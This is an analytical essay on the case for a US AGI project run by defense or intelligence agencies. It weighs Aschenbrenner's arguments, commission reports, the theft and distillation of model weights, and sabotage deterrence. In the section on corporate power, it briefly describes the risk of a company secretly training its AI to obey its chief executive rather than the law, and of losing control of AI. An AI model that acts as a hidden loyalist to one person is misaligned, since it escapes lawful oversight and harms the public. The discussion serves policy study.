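# Arguments for a US AGI project led by defense and intelligence agencies

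## What a defense- or intelligence-led AGI project would be

A defense- or intelligence-led AGI project is a proposed US program in which the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would direct the development of the country's most powerful artificial intelligence. Private companies now direct that work. Supporters often call the idea a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret US Army program that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for it in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. Other writers and two official commissions have made parts of the case, but most have not settled which agency would be in charge.

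AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a group that tests AI models, lists several, including the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The guide also includes an early definition that already covered military uses. It comes from a 1997 paper on international security and describes systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Many people who expect AGI also expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability once AI does the work of AI research, in which case the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short.

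Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training produces over weeks or months of computation. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model if they have enough chips. Labs also keep algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that let them train better models with the same computing power.

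Much of the dispute depends on what "led" means. A project is defense- or intelligence-led if the Pentagon or an intelligence agency has the final say over development, access and use, whoever owns the company. Nationalization, meaning government ownership of a company or its assets, is one way to get that control, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The government could buy a lab and hand it to the Energy Department, or it could own no shares and still control every important decision by contract.

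### Four arrangements and one imaginary lab

Suppose Tamarack, an imaginary frontier lab with a thousand employees, is about to train a model that its researchers expect to reach AGI. The government could have four kinds of relationship with the lab. The answers below are typical, but a particular law or contract could change any of them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights? | Who vets staff? | Who approves a training run? | Who decides on military use? |
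|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ownership | The government | The government, as employer | The agency in charge | The President and the military |
| Joint venture or defense contract | Whoever the contract names | Tamarack hires, the government grants clearances | The agency, under the contract | The President and the military |
| Government supervision | Tamarack | Tamarack, to a standard the government sets | Tamarack, unless a regulator stops it | Tamarack decides whether to sell; the military decides how to use what it buys, within the terms |
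| Ordinary purchasing | Tamarack | Tamarack, except for people on classified work | Tamarack | As under supervision |

Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the one in the second row. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay, he writes that it could be "literal nationalization" but need not be, and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing owns its factories, employs its engineers and sells airliners to anyone, but it can sell stealth fighters only to the government. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the big cloud computing companies, the labs and the government, with the labs agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge.

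The comparison is incomplete because a lab that delivers a set of weights, unlike a manufacturer that delivers a fighter, still has an identical copy. A contract with Tamarack would therefore have to specify what the company may do with its copy, such as whether its public chatbot can keep running on it or whether Tamarack may use it to train a successor. Aschenbrenner mentions a stricter precedent in a footnote. Private firms help make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a completed one. Under that arrangement, Tamarack's researchers could do most of the work, but the finished weights would still be kept in a government facility. He concedes that his own version is "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

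Supervision differs from both of these because a regulator has little power beyond a veto. It can stop Tamarack's training run or require better security and more tests first, but it can't order Tamarack to start a run or to move half its chips from its consumer product to defending the power grid. With ordinary purchasing, the government doesn't even have a veto. It can buy from another company, and Tamarack can refuse to sell.

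An agency has the final say over an AGI project only if it owns the project or controls it by contract. Whether the project is defense-led depends on which agency that is.

### What the 2021 commission recommended

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. People who favor a government AGI project sometimes treat the commission as a forerunner of one, and its findings support parts of their case.

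NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that defending against AI-equipped adversaries without AI was "an invitation to disaster". It called for the Defense Department to reach "military AI readiness" by 2025, which meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood the technology, faster procurement and new ways of fighting. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that both the department and the intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" by 2025. This is a program for adopting AI, in which the armed forces would learn to buy and use systems built mostly by others.

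The commissioners also looked outside the Pentagon for funding and leadership. They wanted non-defense funding for AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, and they wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the Vice President, to write and oversee a national technology strategy. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) called the strategy "too complicated for any one department or agency to lead" because it cut across security, economic and technology policy. The commissioners also wrote that most AI progress should stay with companies and universities, and that the government had to become "a better customer and a better partner". Of the four arrangements, this is ordinary purchasing, combined with a great deal of public research funding.

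NSCAI's final report says very little about AGI. The passage on more general AI in its chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* begins by describing existing systems' abilities as narrow and fundamentally different from human ones. In the January draft, the same passage went on to call breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", while urging the country to keep working toward them. People who held that view in 2021 had no reason to design a crash program.

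The commissioners were wary of historical analogies too. The executive summary begins, "No comfortable historical reference captures the impact" of AI on national security, and rejects comparisons with the stealth bomber, the race to the moon and electricity. In their letter, Schmidt and Work did cite one precedent, the interstate highways, on which Congress agreed to spend $10 billion in 1956. They used it to justify the cost of their proposals and did not mention military control.

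The commission supplied premises for such a project by arguing that AI matters to military power, that China is a serious rival, and that the government is behind. But it did not propose an AGI project, under the Pentagon or anyone else. Similarly, Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, argues in his book *The Technological Republic* (2025) that engineers owe more to national defense, but he does not propose an AGI project.

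### The "Manhattan Project-like program" of 2024

The official call for a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory commission that Congress created in 2000. According to the front page of USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), the commissioners study the security implications of trade with China and recommend laws and policies. On November 19, 2024, they sent Congress 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. All 12 members voted for the report.

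USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) proposes that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies for the program, and fund those contracts. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. A chipmaker, for example, would have to fill the project's order before an online retailer's.

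That gives the Pentagon influence over supplies but not control of the project. The commissioners named no lead agency and didn't say who would own the resulting model or decide on its use. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report from the day of publication, that they stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the atomic bomb and the Apollo moon landings had both relied on contracts with industry. But the Army ran the bomb program and NASA, a civilian agency, ran Apollo, so these precedents don't settle who should lead.

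The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the full 793-page report on the day it appeared. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the recommendations. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. He added that the lack of evidence didn't prove the claim false. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and shouldn't wait for a warning from the intelligence agencies, which may be a reason to prepare but isn't evidence that China is racing.

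Lovely also pointed out a flaw in the commission's definition of AGI. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans, which describes AGI, but then requires them to beat the sharpest minds at every task, which describes superintelligence. This matters for a program that is supposed to write contracts, because a contractor could meet the first requirement and be years away from meeting the second.

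A more concrete plan came in January 2025 from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded after his commission closed. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the incoming President, proposed several parallel "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. One was a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where a general officer would lead the work and the President's AI czar would oversee it. This is a borderline case under the definition above, because the general would run the site but the White House might well keep the final say. The memo left "the nationalization issue" for the government to clarify. The time frame was the main change since 2021. Schmidt's commission had put general AI decades away in its draft, and four years later his think tank expected "the next level of AGI" within the year.

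### Aschenbrenner's forecast and his recommendation

Aschenbrenner explains at length why the government in particular should build AGI, a question on which the 2024 commission and SCSP spent little time. His essay first extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms, which lead him to expect AGI around 2027. He then expects AI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence by about 2030. Later chapters cover the industrial build-out, the labs' weak security, the difficulty of controlling systems smarter than their makers, and the contest with China. The essay then turns to the government's role, which he calls The Project.

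That chapter makes two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is a forecast that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this his main claim and describes it as "not normative, but descriptive." He predicts that scientists and officials will agree on what is happening as capabilities jump and the first frightening demonstrations arrive. He also expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power.

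He supports the forecast with two historical cases. In late February 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Albert Einstein signed his letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. In both cases, the government acted on an enormous scale after long neglect. But neither case involved the government absorbing companies that had already built the technology, since there was no private bomb industry to take over in 1941. The forecast is also imprecise. He expects a project "in some form", and in places says only that the national security state will get "very heavily involved". Strict supervision of private labs might count as heavy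 involvement, but it would fall well short of a project under government command, so whether the forecast is coming true depends on which version is being judged.

In his second claim, he recommends The Project as "the only sane one" of the available options. He does so somewhat reluctantly, because he describes himself as a believer in the private sector who would almost never want heavy government involvement in an industry. He is also not confident that a government project would be competent. He wants Congress involved, unlike in the 1940s, and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials.

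The forecast that the government will run an AGI project could be right even if the recommendation that it should is wrong, and vice versa. Aschenbrenner connects the two at one point by arguing that if the project is inevitable, starting early is better than starting late, because officials would have time to secure the labs before their secrets were lost. That is reasonable advice for someone who already accepts the forecast, but it isn't a reason to want the project. People who think the project is dangerous could take the same forecast as a reason to start opposing it now.

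### The argument in premises

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his steps. With the unstated ones filled in, the case for a defense- or intelligence-led project goes like this:

1. AGI will arrive within a few years, and superintelligence soon after it.
2. Superintelligence will decide the military balance, so that a lead of even a few months could settle a war.
3. Foreign intelligence services will try to steal the weights and the algorithmic secrets, and no private company can keep them out without help from US intelligence agencies.
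4. No chief executive or nonprofit board should command that much power. It belongs under a chain of command, an ordered set of people entitled to give and approve orders and answerable for them, with an elected government at the top.
5. During an intelligence explosion somebody will have to make fast and costly decisions about safety, and a government project would make them better than companies racing one another.
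6. Neither supervision nor ordinary purchasing can provide the security, command and speed that this requires.
7. Within the government, the final say should go to a defense or intelligence agency.
8. Therefore the United States should place AGI development under a defense- or intelligence-led project.

The date in the first premise affects the rest of the argument. One objection, made in a reply to Aschenbrenner in Lawfare, is that if scientists and policymakers have another decade, they don't need desperate measures to win a race by 2027 and can use the time for safety research and diplomacy. This objection depends on the slower forecast being right.

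Aschenbrenner's main argument is the risk of espionage, of which the consultancy Gladstone AI has also gathered evidence. He thinks security alone is "sufficient to necessitate the government project". He argues only briefly against supervision, saying that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly but that an intelligence explosion will be "more like fighting a war". He gives almost no argument for putting a government project under a defense or intelligence agency. He uses "the government" and "the national security state" interchangeably, and when he explains why Americans can trust the state with such power, he lists mostly civilian safeguards, including the constitution, the courts, and checks and balances.

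## Military importance and the threat of espionage

Aschenbrenner's military argument depends mostly on how fast AI could do research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on the contest with China, he supposes that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could make a century's progress in military technology in less than a decade. He thinks a country that reached superintelligence a year or two later would have no chance against the resulting weapons. In *The Project*, he concludes that the AGI effort will have to be "integrally a defense project", whoever nominally owns it.

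### How much a lead would be worth

His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was about the same size but had, by his estimate, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Few people would dispute that a gap of that size can decide a war, but it is much less clear that a short lead in AI would create one. The coalition already had its weapons, and crews trained to use them, when it went to war. A lab that is a year ahead has a better model, but someone still has to turn its designs into missiles and drones. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do that quickly, and he thinks superhuman hacking might disable an opponent's forces without any factories. He is less confident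 that a lead of months would be decisive than a lead of years. He calls it "plausible" only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months could separate human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

Nuclear weapons are a further difficulty, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities isn't at that enemy's mercy. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too, by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones, and shooting down any remaining missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take this possibility seriously, but they distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could override deterrence as well. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is at best evidence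 that subnuclear dominance is possible. There is no known example of a strategic monopoly over another nuclear power, and the case for one rests on forecasts about technology that doesn't exist.

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the policy research organization RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, reject the idea that AGI would be a single decisive weapon. Their 2025 paper, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this "wonder weapon" view dangerous and misguided. They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology, so that the advantage would go to the country that applied it most widely, in its economy as well as its armed forces. The disagreement is largely about speed. If AI takes years to spread through factories and armies, their advice, a national program of education and small-business support, looks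 sound. If an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence within months, that program will come too late to affect the military balance. Neither side has evidence that settles which will happen.

Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the weapons, it doesn't follow that the Pentagon should direct the research. The B-29 bomber, his own example, cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, yet Boeing built it in partnership with the military and then drew on its experience with bombers to make the 707 airliner. Military importance is a good reason for the armed forces to have access to superintelligence and for the government to limit who else does, but a weaker reason for an agency to decide what researchers train next.

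### Why Aschenbrenner thinks security needs a government project

The espionage argument is meant to fill that gap. Aschenbrenner makes it in *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Once China understands what AGI is worth, stealing it will become its intelligence services' top priority.
2. The theft of the weights, or of the algorithmic secrets, would wipe out most or all of the American lead.
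3. No private company can stop a determined state.
4. The US government, and its intelligence agencies in particular, can.
5. Therefore the government has to run the project.

Aschenbrenner treats weights and algorithmic secrets separately because they need protection at different times. A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have gained little. He most fears that, just before an intelligence explosion, China could steal a model that can do AI research and use it to start an explosion of its own. Algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier, since labs are already working out the methods that AGI will require. He thinks those secrets could be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. In June 2024 he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

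*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by RAND researchers, has since examined how hard those secrets are to keep. It notes that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so the secrets are valuable. Unlike model weights, which a company can lock on a few servers, the secrets exist in code, chat messages and people's heads. The study lists 44 ways to obtain them. The experts the researchers consulted considered human sources, including employees who talk too much, highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

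Aschenbrenner relies heavily on one unnamed security expert for the claim that no company can keep a state out. The expert estimated that China could probably steal the weights if the theft were its top priority, even after a crash program of private security, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. Aschenbrenner adds that the government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers. But he concedes that private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, since quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. So step 3 applies to a top-priority campaign that he thought China had not yet begun.

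### Gladstone's interviews and the public record

The largest body of testimony on the labs' security is in Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), based on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and data center builders. Harris and Harris write that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has sources or access inside them.

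Dozens of sources described weak security at the labs. One, a former OpenAI researcher, said that flaws that could have exposed the company's most valuable model weights went unfixed for months after staff reported them. Several people said that labs had improved somewhat over the previous year, but not enough to resist an attack by a state.

The claim that China is already inside every lab has much weaker support. It closely follows the assessment of one unnamed former defense official with counterintelligence experience. Other anonymous sources described actual thefts. In an earlier Gladstone investigation, lab insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and a former senior intelligence official spoke of non-public cases involving Google research. But the report's statement that the United States "should assume" China knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets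 is a sensible rule for planning a defense, not a finding. The report adds in a note that it has no specific information about which Chinese companies received those secrets.

Readers outside government can't check much of this. The authors withheld most names and blacked out many passages, randomizing the length of the gaps. They had good reasons, since sources could lose their jobs and attackers could use the details, and they offer private briefings to officials. Still, the public can't tell whether the sources had seen separate breaches or had all heard about the same one. People worried about security are also more likely to talk to a firm known for investigating it.

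The public record shows both theft and copying. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted code into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner thinks a company could learn to stop this kind of theft by itself.

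The copying appears to have been on a much larger scale. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and spies on foreign ones, published an advisory with the government's cybersecurity agency and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of copying American models' abilities since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms used distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. They collected those answers over millions of exchanges with models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, often through resellers that hid who was asking.

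Distillation doesn't require a copy of the weights, so soldiers around the data center wouldn't have stopped it. A secret government project would stop it, but only by refusing to sell access to its models to anyone, including legitimate customers. The campaigns are some evidence against the view that China already has everything, because a firm with a model's weights has less reason to pay for its answers. The evidence isn't strong, since Chinese intelligence could have files that it hasn't shared with companies.

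The agencies' record makes step 4 doubtful. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Aschenbrenner's own list of what foreign spies can do includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Soviet spies stole the design of the bomb from the Manhattan Project, which the Army guarded. The agencies know things about state attackers that companies don't, so their help would probably make theft harder, but that is a weaker claim than saying they can prevent it.

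### From protection to leadership

Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. The NSA could test the defenses of Tamarack, the imaginary lab, every week, while a federal agency vetted its thousand employees and troops guarded its data center. This would still be government supervision, though with an unusual amount of help, because Tamarack would have the final say on which model to train, when to stop and whom to sell to.

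Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar case for government involvement. Of their five security levels, the first two are basic good practice, and an ordinary company could probably manage the third. The top two involve isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel, and "might require support from the national security community". Harris and Harris, whose warnings go further than most, write that the existing labs need excellent security even if there is never a national project. They want the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab, and officials to share intelligence about threats with the labs regularly. But they report that the government's process for Top Secret clearances is too slow, and that commercial background checks from the right firms would be faster and better.

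Aschenbrenner would reply that the labs won't accept such measures voluntarily. If strict security slows research by 10 percent, a lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab adopted it. He is right about the incentive, but a security rule that binds every lab would solve the problem. Regulators routinely impose burdensome rules on whole industries without taking over management of the companies.

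A better reason to think that protection could turn into control is that the strictest security rules determine where people work, whom they may talk to and who gets hired. If the government had to secure a lab in a hurry, somebody would be trading research speed against security every day, and Harris and Harris want people with full access to intelligence assessments to make those choices. An agency with that power could delay a training run indefinitely by refusing to certify the building, and Tamarack's managers would have trouble overruling it, whatever the contract said about who was in charge. Very strict security therefore probably gives an intelligence agency a strong veto, but not a reason to choose the lab's research goals or decide how anyone uses the finished model.

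Gladstone also argues that defense alone would fail, so a project must include operations against rival projects abroad. Only a government can properly carry out such operations, but American agencies could disrupt a Chinese lab without running a US lab themselves.

Strict security has drawbacks whoever is in charge. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that security strong enough to keep out state attackers would greatly slow safety research, along with everything else. It could also shrink the workforce. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, and they concede that there is a direct trade-off between security and technical talent. A project that lost a third of its best people to the clearance process might slow down enough to lose its lead, even if it prevented theft.

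### Would a project invite sabotage?

"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged the government in 2021 to adopt AI faster. The paper agrees that superintelligence could bring military dominance, and argues that this is exactly why an open bid for it would fail. If the United States lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, rivals would be at its mercy. Rivals would therefore have a motive to sabotage the project before it finished. The paper pictures the project as a desert compound that satellites could easily watch. Rivals could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike the data centers. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual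 assured destruction of the Cold War.

Harris and Harris accept much of this. Everyone they consulted agreed that a project's energy use would make it impossible to hide. A special forces operator told them that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of a $2 billion data center. The center's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. But they argue that sabotage is "just as likely" if private companies do the work, since a rival would fear the superintelligence either way.

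*Superintelligence Strategy* partly supports them. It says that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way with corporate money, and the danger it describes comes from what a project could achieve, whoever owns it. Even so, the evidence doesn't establish that an attack would be "just as likely" whoever runs the project. Military command and a declared aim of dominance would make the model's purpose clear to China, and a single merged project would give it one target instead of several. But an attacker might expect less retaliation for hitting a company than for hitting a military base. Nobody knows how these effects would balance out. The objection is also aimed at the pursuit of a monopoly, so it would also apply to a civilian department with the same goal.

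Good security may even make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them. A frightened rival would then have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war.

### The Manhattan Project analogy and the race

Comparing AI to the atomic bomb has become routine. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over at least fifty others, and quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She finds the analogy useful as a warning about single individuals with enormous power. But she points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use, whereas an AI model does its damage after a company releases it to the public, when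 some users turn it to hacking or biological weapons. If misuse by the public is the main danger, the most important decision is whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and a regulator with a veto could make that decision.

Chessen and Martell think the Manhattan Project is a bad model even for a government that wants a huge program, because it was secret and had a single goal. Apollo cost about the same share of national income, roughly 0.4 percent a year, but it was public and its technology spread to many other uses. They also expect secret military AI to arouse the same suspicion as nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but became unpopular partly because people associated it with the bomb. They call the most expensive models national assets that need protection from theft, but they also want AI knowledge to spread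 widely, and they don't explain how to do both.

Aschenbrenner also uses this history to argue for secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and, with no published result to correct them, turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner says doomed their program. This is a good argument for secrecy, but Fermi withheld his result at the urging of other scientists, without military enforcement, more than a year before the full-scale American project began.

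The most serious objection to the security framing is that it helps cause the race it describes. Chessen and Martell warn that modeling AI policy on the Manhattan Project "could spark exactly the kind of militarized race" that Americans want to avoid. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the most dangerous parts of the arms race. Harris and Harris grant that an American project would invite China to speed up, though they doubt China could go much faster than it already is. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the German threat had largely faded by the time the Manhattan Project got going. If that is right, a project can outlast the danger that justified it, and officials would need to keep checking how close the rival was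 to AGI.

Aschenbrenner answers that the race will happen anyway and that the safest course is to be well ahead. He argues that with a two-year lead, but not a two-month one, the United States could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control. He considers a treaty fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to break it and race for superintelligence.

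This is a reasonable answer if the lead is long and the project doesn't shorten it by provoking China. But it conflicts with the military argument, because an agency that believes a lead of a few months could decide a war will be very reluctant to spend six months on safety. The more firmly its leaders believe this, the larger the lead they will want before they agree to slow down.

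## Who should command the most powerful AI

Aschenbrenner's argument about command does not depend on the threat of Chinese espionage. His premise in *The Project* is that superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence. He argues that democracies put weapons under elected governments, and that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear arsenal by giving private companies their own. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board that could decide to seize it. He thinks the radical proposal is to continue as now, letting executives acquire military power and hoping they turn out to be benevolent dictators.

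He calls the rest of the argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lived institutions over newly designed ones. He writes that the US military could already seize power, but the constitution, the courts and generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders have prevented it for hundreds of years. The labs' special governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He gives no example, but he probably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

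This is a good reason not to leave a chief executive in command of a superweapon. It is also a reason for a government project only if a company could become that powerful and the government would have to run the lab to prevent it.

### Could a company overpower a state?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks an AI company could overpower nations. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she explains that the top labs have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, so customers can switch between their models. An intelligence explosion could end that by widening the leader's advantage so much that every other AI system might be too weak to defend against the leader's.

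The leading company could then sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on a system that the company might have trained to obey its chief executive. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Both scenarios depend on a fast intelligence explosion, because if progress stays gradual, competitors catch up and no company gets so far ahead.

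Cotra agrees with Aschenbrenner that private companies shouldn't have the power of nation states, but she proposes two different rules as remedies. One would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. The other would require it to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would check compliance with both. This is government supervision, and it would leave Tamarack, the imaginary lab, in charge of its own research. The first rule has a serious drawback, though, because Chinese firms could use resellers to query and copy any model that Tamarack had to sell to everyone.

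### What Karp and Zamiska ask of companies

Aschenbrenner ends his chapter by telling fellow researchers that it will be their duty to serve when the government calls. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, wrote a book about that duty, *The Technological Republic* (2025), in which they argue that Silicon Valley has forgotten its origins.

The first part of the book is a history that runs from the Manhattan Project to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Robbins in *The Technological Republic (Review)*. It includes the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe and the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider. Karp and Zamiska then ask why an industry that began this way devotes itself to photo-sharing apps. Rosado, in a favorable review titled *The Technological Republic*, dates the shift to the 2000s, when dating apps, social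 media and online shopping became profitable and drew away the most talented engineers.

Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary posted on social media in April 2026, begins with the claim that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt" and that its engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". The debt comes from public money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* that Karp and Zamiska credit a partnership between government and industry with funding the research behind rockets, satellites and pharmaceuticals. They also think that deterrence will soon rest on AI instead of nuclear weapons, and that America's adversaries won't stop to debate whether to build AI weapons.

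Karp and Zamiska want technology companies to take military work and to keep it when employees protest. Google did the opposite in 2018, declining to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI program, after staff protests. Palantir took on the work. The book's demands for the rest of society include reconsidering the all-volunteer army and reviving a shared national culture. RevDem's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), another review, reports that Karp and Zamiska see national cohesion as necessary for American dominance.

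The book calls for a "new Manhattan Project" for AI, which makes its position sound closer to Aschenbrenner's than it is. In an endorsement, the historian Niall Ferguson says the project's aim is victory in "the AI-enabled wars of the future", which suggests a program for military AI. A review in The American Conservative suggests that Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture with government backing, may already meet the demand. Companies own Stargate, so it could qualify only if "Manhattan Project" means a large national effort rather than one commanded by an agency. The same review quotes the book's advice that the public sector should adopt the best of Silicon Valley's culture. Karp and Zamiska want the government to learn from the engineers, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to move the engineers to a secure site under the government.

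Karp warned in 2026 that nationalization might happen, but he did not recommend it. He has a commercial interest in partnership, because Palantir sells software to the military. Robbins, who enjoyed much of the book, writes that it builds toward the conclusion that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems. The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, a much harsher review, says the theme of engineers' lack of ties to the nation resurfaces at random points and never becomes a thesis.

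Even if engineers owe the country something for the research it funded, that duty doesn't determine the terms on which they should work for it. A company could accept the duty, sell to the Pentagon and still refuse to allow particular uses of its products.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), gives the undisputed facts of Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon over restrictions on the use of its Claude models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal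 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to run them. He also wrote that military decisions belong to the department, and that it was free to choose another contractor.

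Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to accept. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk, excluding it from defense systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

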